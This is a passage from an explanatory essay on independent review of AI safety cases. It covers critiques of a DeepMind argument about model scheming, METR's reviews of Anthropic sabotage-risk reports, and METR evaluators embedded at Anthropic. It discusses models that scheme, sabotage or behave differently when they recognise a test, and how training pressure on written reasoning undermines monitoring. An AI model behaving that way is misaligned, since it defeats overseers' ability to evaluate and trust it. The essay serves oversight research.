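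Nobody reviewed the same argument without the map, so it's unclear how much the structured method contributed. Many of the faults were already on the lists of doubts that the reviewers wrote after their first reading, and people with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more of them. When the team went back to those lists at the end, they found a few significant points that the structured analysis had never developed. One was that the argument assumes a model either can or can't scheme, when it might be partly able to.

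Barrett and colleagues also held the argument to a demanding standard by judging it as the basis for deploying a system, though they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. They praised its clear structure and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. They reported no reply from DeepMind to their findings and no change to the argument. DeepMind had expected the argument to cover immediate successors to the model for about four months, a period that ended well before the review appeared.

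### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic writes its safety arguments mainly in prose, and it has given the evaluator METR much better access than Barrett and colleagues had. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed this report and two later ones.

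| Subject of the review | Published | Time from start | Anthropic's control over publication | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | 10 weeks | Check for confidential material | METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 4 weeks | Redactions and a veto | METR dropped eight issues |
| AI models automating research | May 2026 | 9 weeks | Redactions and a veto | METR dropped two issues, expecting a correction |

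When METR reviews a report from Anthropic, it rates each main claim separately on whether Anthropic has provided enough information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, rates 15 claims. The reviewers had no significant complaint about the information but found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the claims.

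The reviewers found some of the kinds of weakness that a map can show. Anthropic had described eight routes by which sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and METR noticed that the arguments about three of them relied on the same assessment of the model's behaviour. METR doubted that this assessment was sensitive enough, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and this doubt weakened all three arguments.

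A map would still have saved METR some work. For the review of automated research, METR's staff had to decide which claims the argument depended on, because Anthropic hadn't marked them. In the pilot review, METR asked Anthropic to state which pieces of evidence were critical, so that readers could tell which ones would change the conclusion if wrong.

### What METR could check

For the pilot, METR's staff read the unredacted report, an internal review and samples of test data. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One item concerned the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Training that rewards or penalises the content of this reasoning makes it less reliable evidence of what the model is doing.

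Anthropic first said that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the models. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exchange and does not suggest that anyone tried to mislead the reviewers. Anthropic's staff seem to have been wrong about their own training process, so a map they drew at the time would have contained the same mistake.

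METR had to take other answers on trust. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

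For its Opus 4.6 review, METR also relied on private correspondence, asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Some answers resolved concerns. In another, Anthropic said that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably scored lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments. METR also ran the model itself, so it didn't depend entirely on what Anthropic told it.

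### What changed, and what METR accepted anyway

A developer can shorten a reviewer's list of issues by improving its document without improving its evidence. METR sent Anthropic its draft review of the Opus 4.6 report on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later, probably too soon to have redone the tests. The eight issues that METR then dropped were mostly about unclear or missing reasoning. METR's main disagreement, about whether the tests would have caught a hidden problem, remained.

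METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That track record is reasonable evidence about the risk, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

The gap between argument and conclusion was wider in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of it automating dangerous research was therefore very low. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, according to Anthropic, believed the model met that threshold.

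Five of the 16 had first given a different answer and changed their minds when Anthropic followed up. Anthropic had disclosed this elsewhere. METR worried that a follow-up conversation could pressure people to give the safer answer, but the summaries Anthropic sent of the conversations gave it no reason to think this had happened. The correspondence also showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers and one blank. In its original review, summarised by METR (2026), METR treated the miscount as a significant issue.

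The survey's bigger flaw was that its most sceptical answer put the model's chance of meeting the threshold within three months at less than 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero, so even 16 such answers couldn't establish that the risk was very low. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field.

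A team that recorded only "METR agrees" would lose all of this. According to its list of publications, METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, in October and November.

### Reviewers inside the companies

How much a reviewer can see depends heavily on what the developer allows. Google was one of four companies that gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety argument from Google without any such access and published their review in April. They recommend that trusted reviewers be able to run tests themselves, read samples of the model's activity and watch the safeguards working. Where that isn't possible, they ask for at least logs, examples of failures and proof that the safeguards were in use.

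Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced that six METR staff would work inside the company. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic no longer has the veto it held over METR's reviews in the spring. It can still require redactions in a few preset categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

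The six evaluators can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or, by default, the design of the models. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share design details when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Withholding the design could matter because one item on METR's pilot checklist was about how much computation a model does between the words it writes, which depends partly on its design.

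UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are far too few. He expects the reviewers to receive as many documents as employees do and to spend most of their time keeping up. His concern is reasonable, but six people can find something important without reading everything. METR found the miscounted survey answer with far less access. A map of the argument could help an embedded team decide which evidence to open first.

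A map can show a reviewer outside the company that a claim rests on a piece of evidence, but not whether the evidence is good. When Barrett and colleagues found no threat modelling in DeepMind's paper, they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never done any or had kept it private. Anthropic's survey would have appeared on a map as a circle with a label such as "Staff survey: none of 16 think the model meets the threshold". The circle and the arrow leading to it would have been correctly placed, but a reviewer who couldn't open the survey would have had no way to discover the missing answer.
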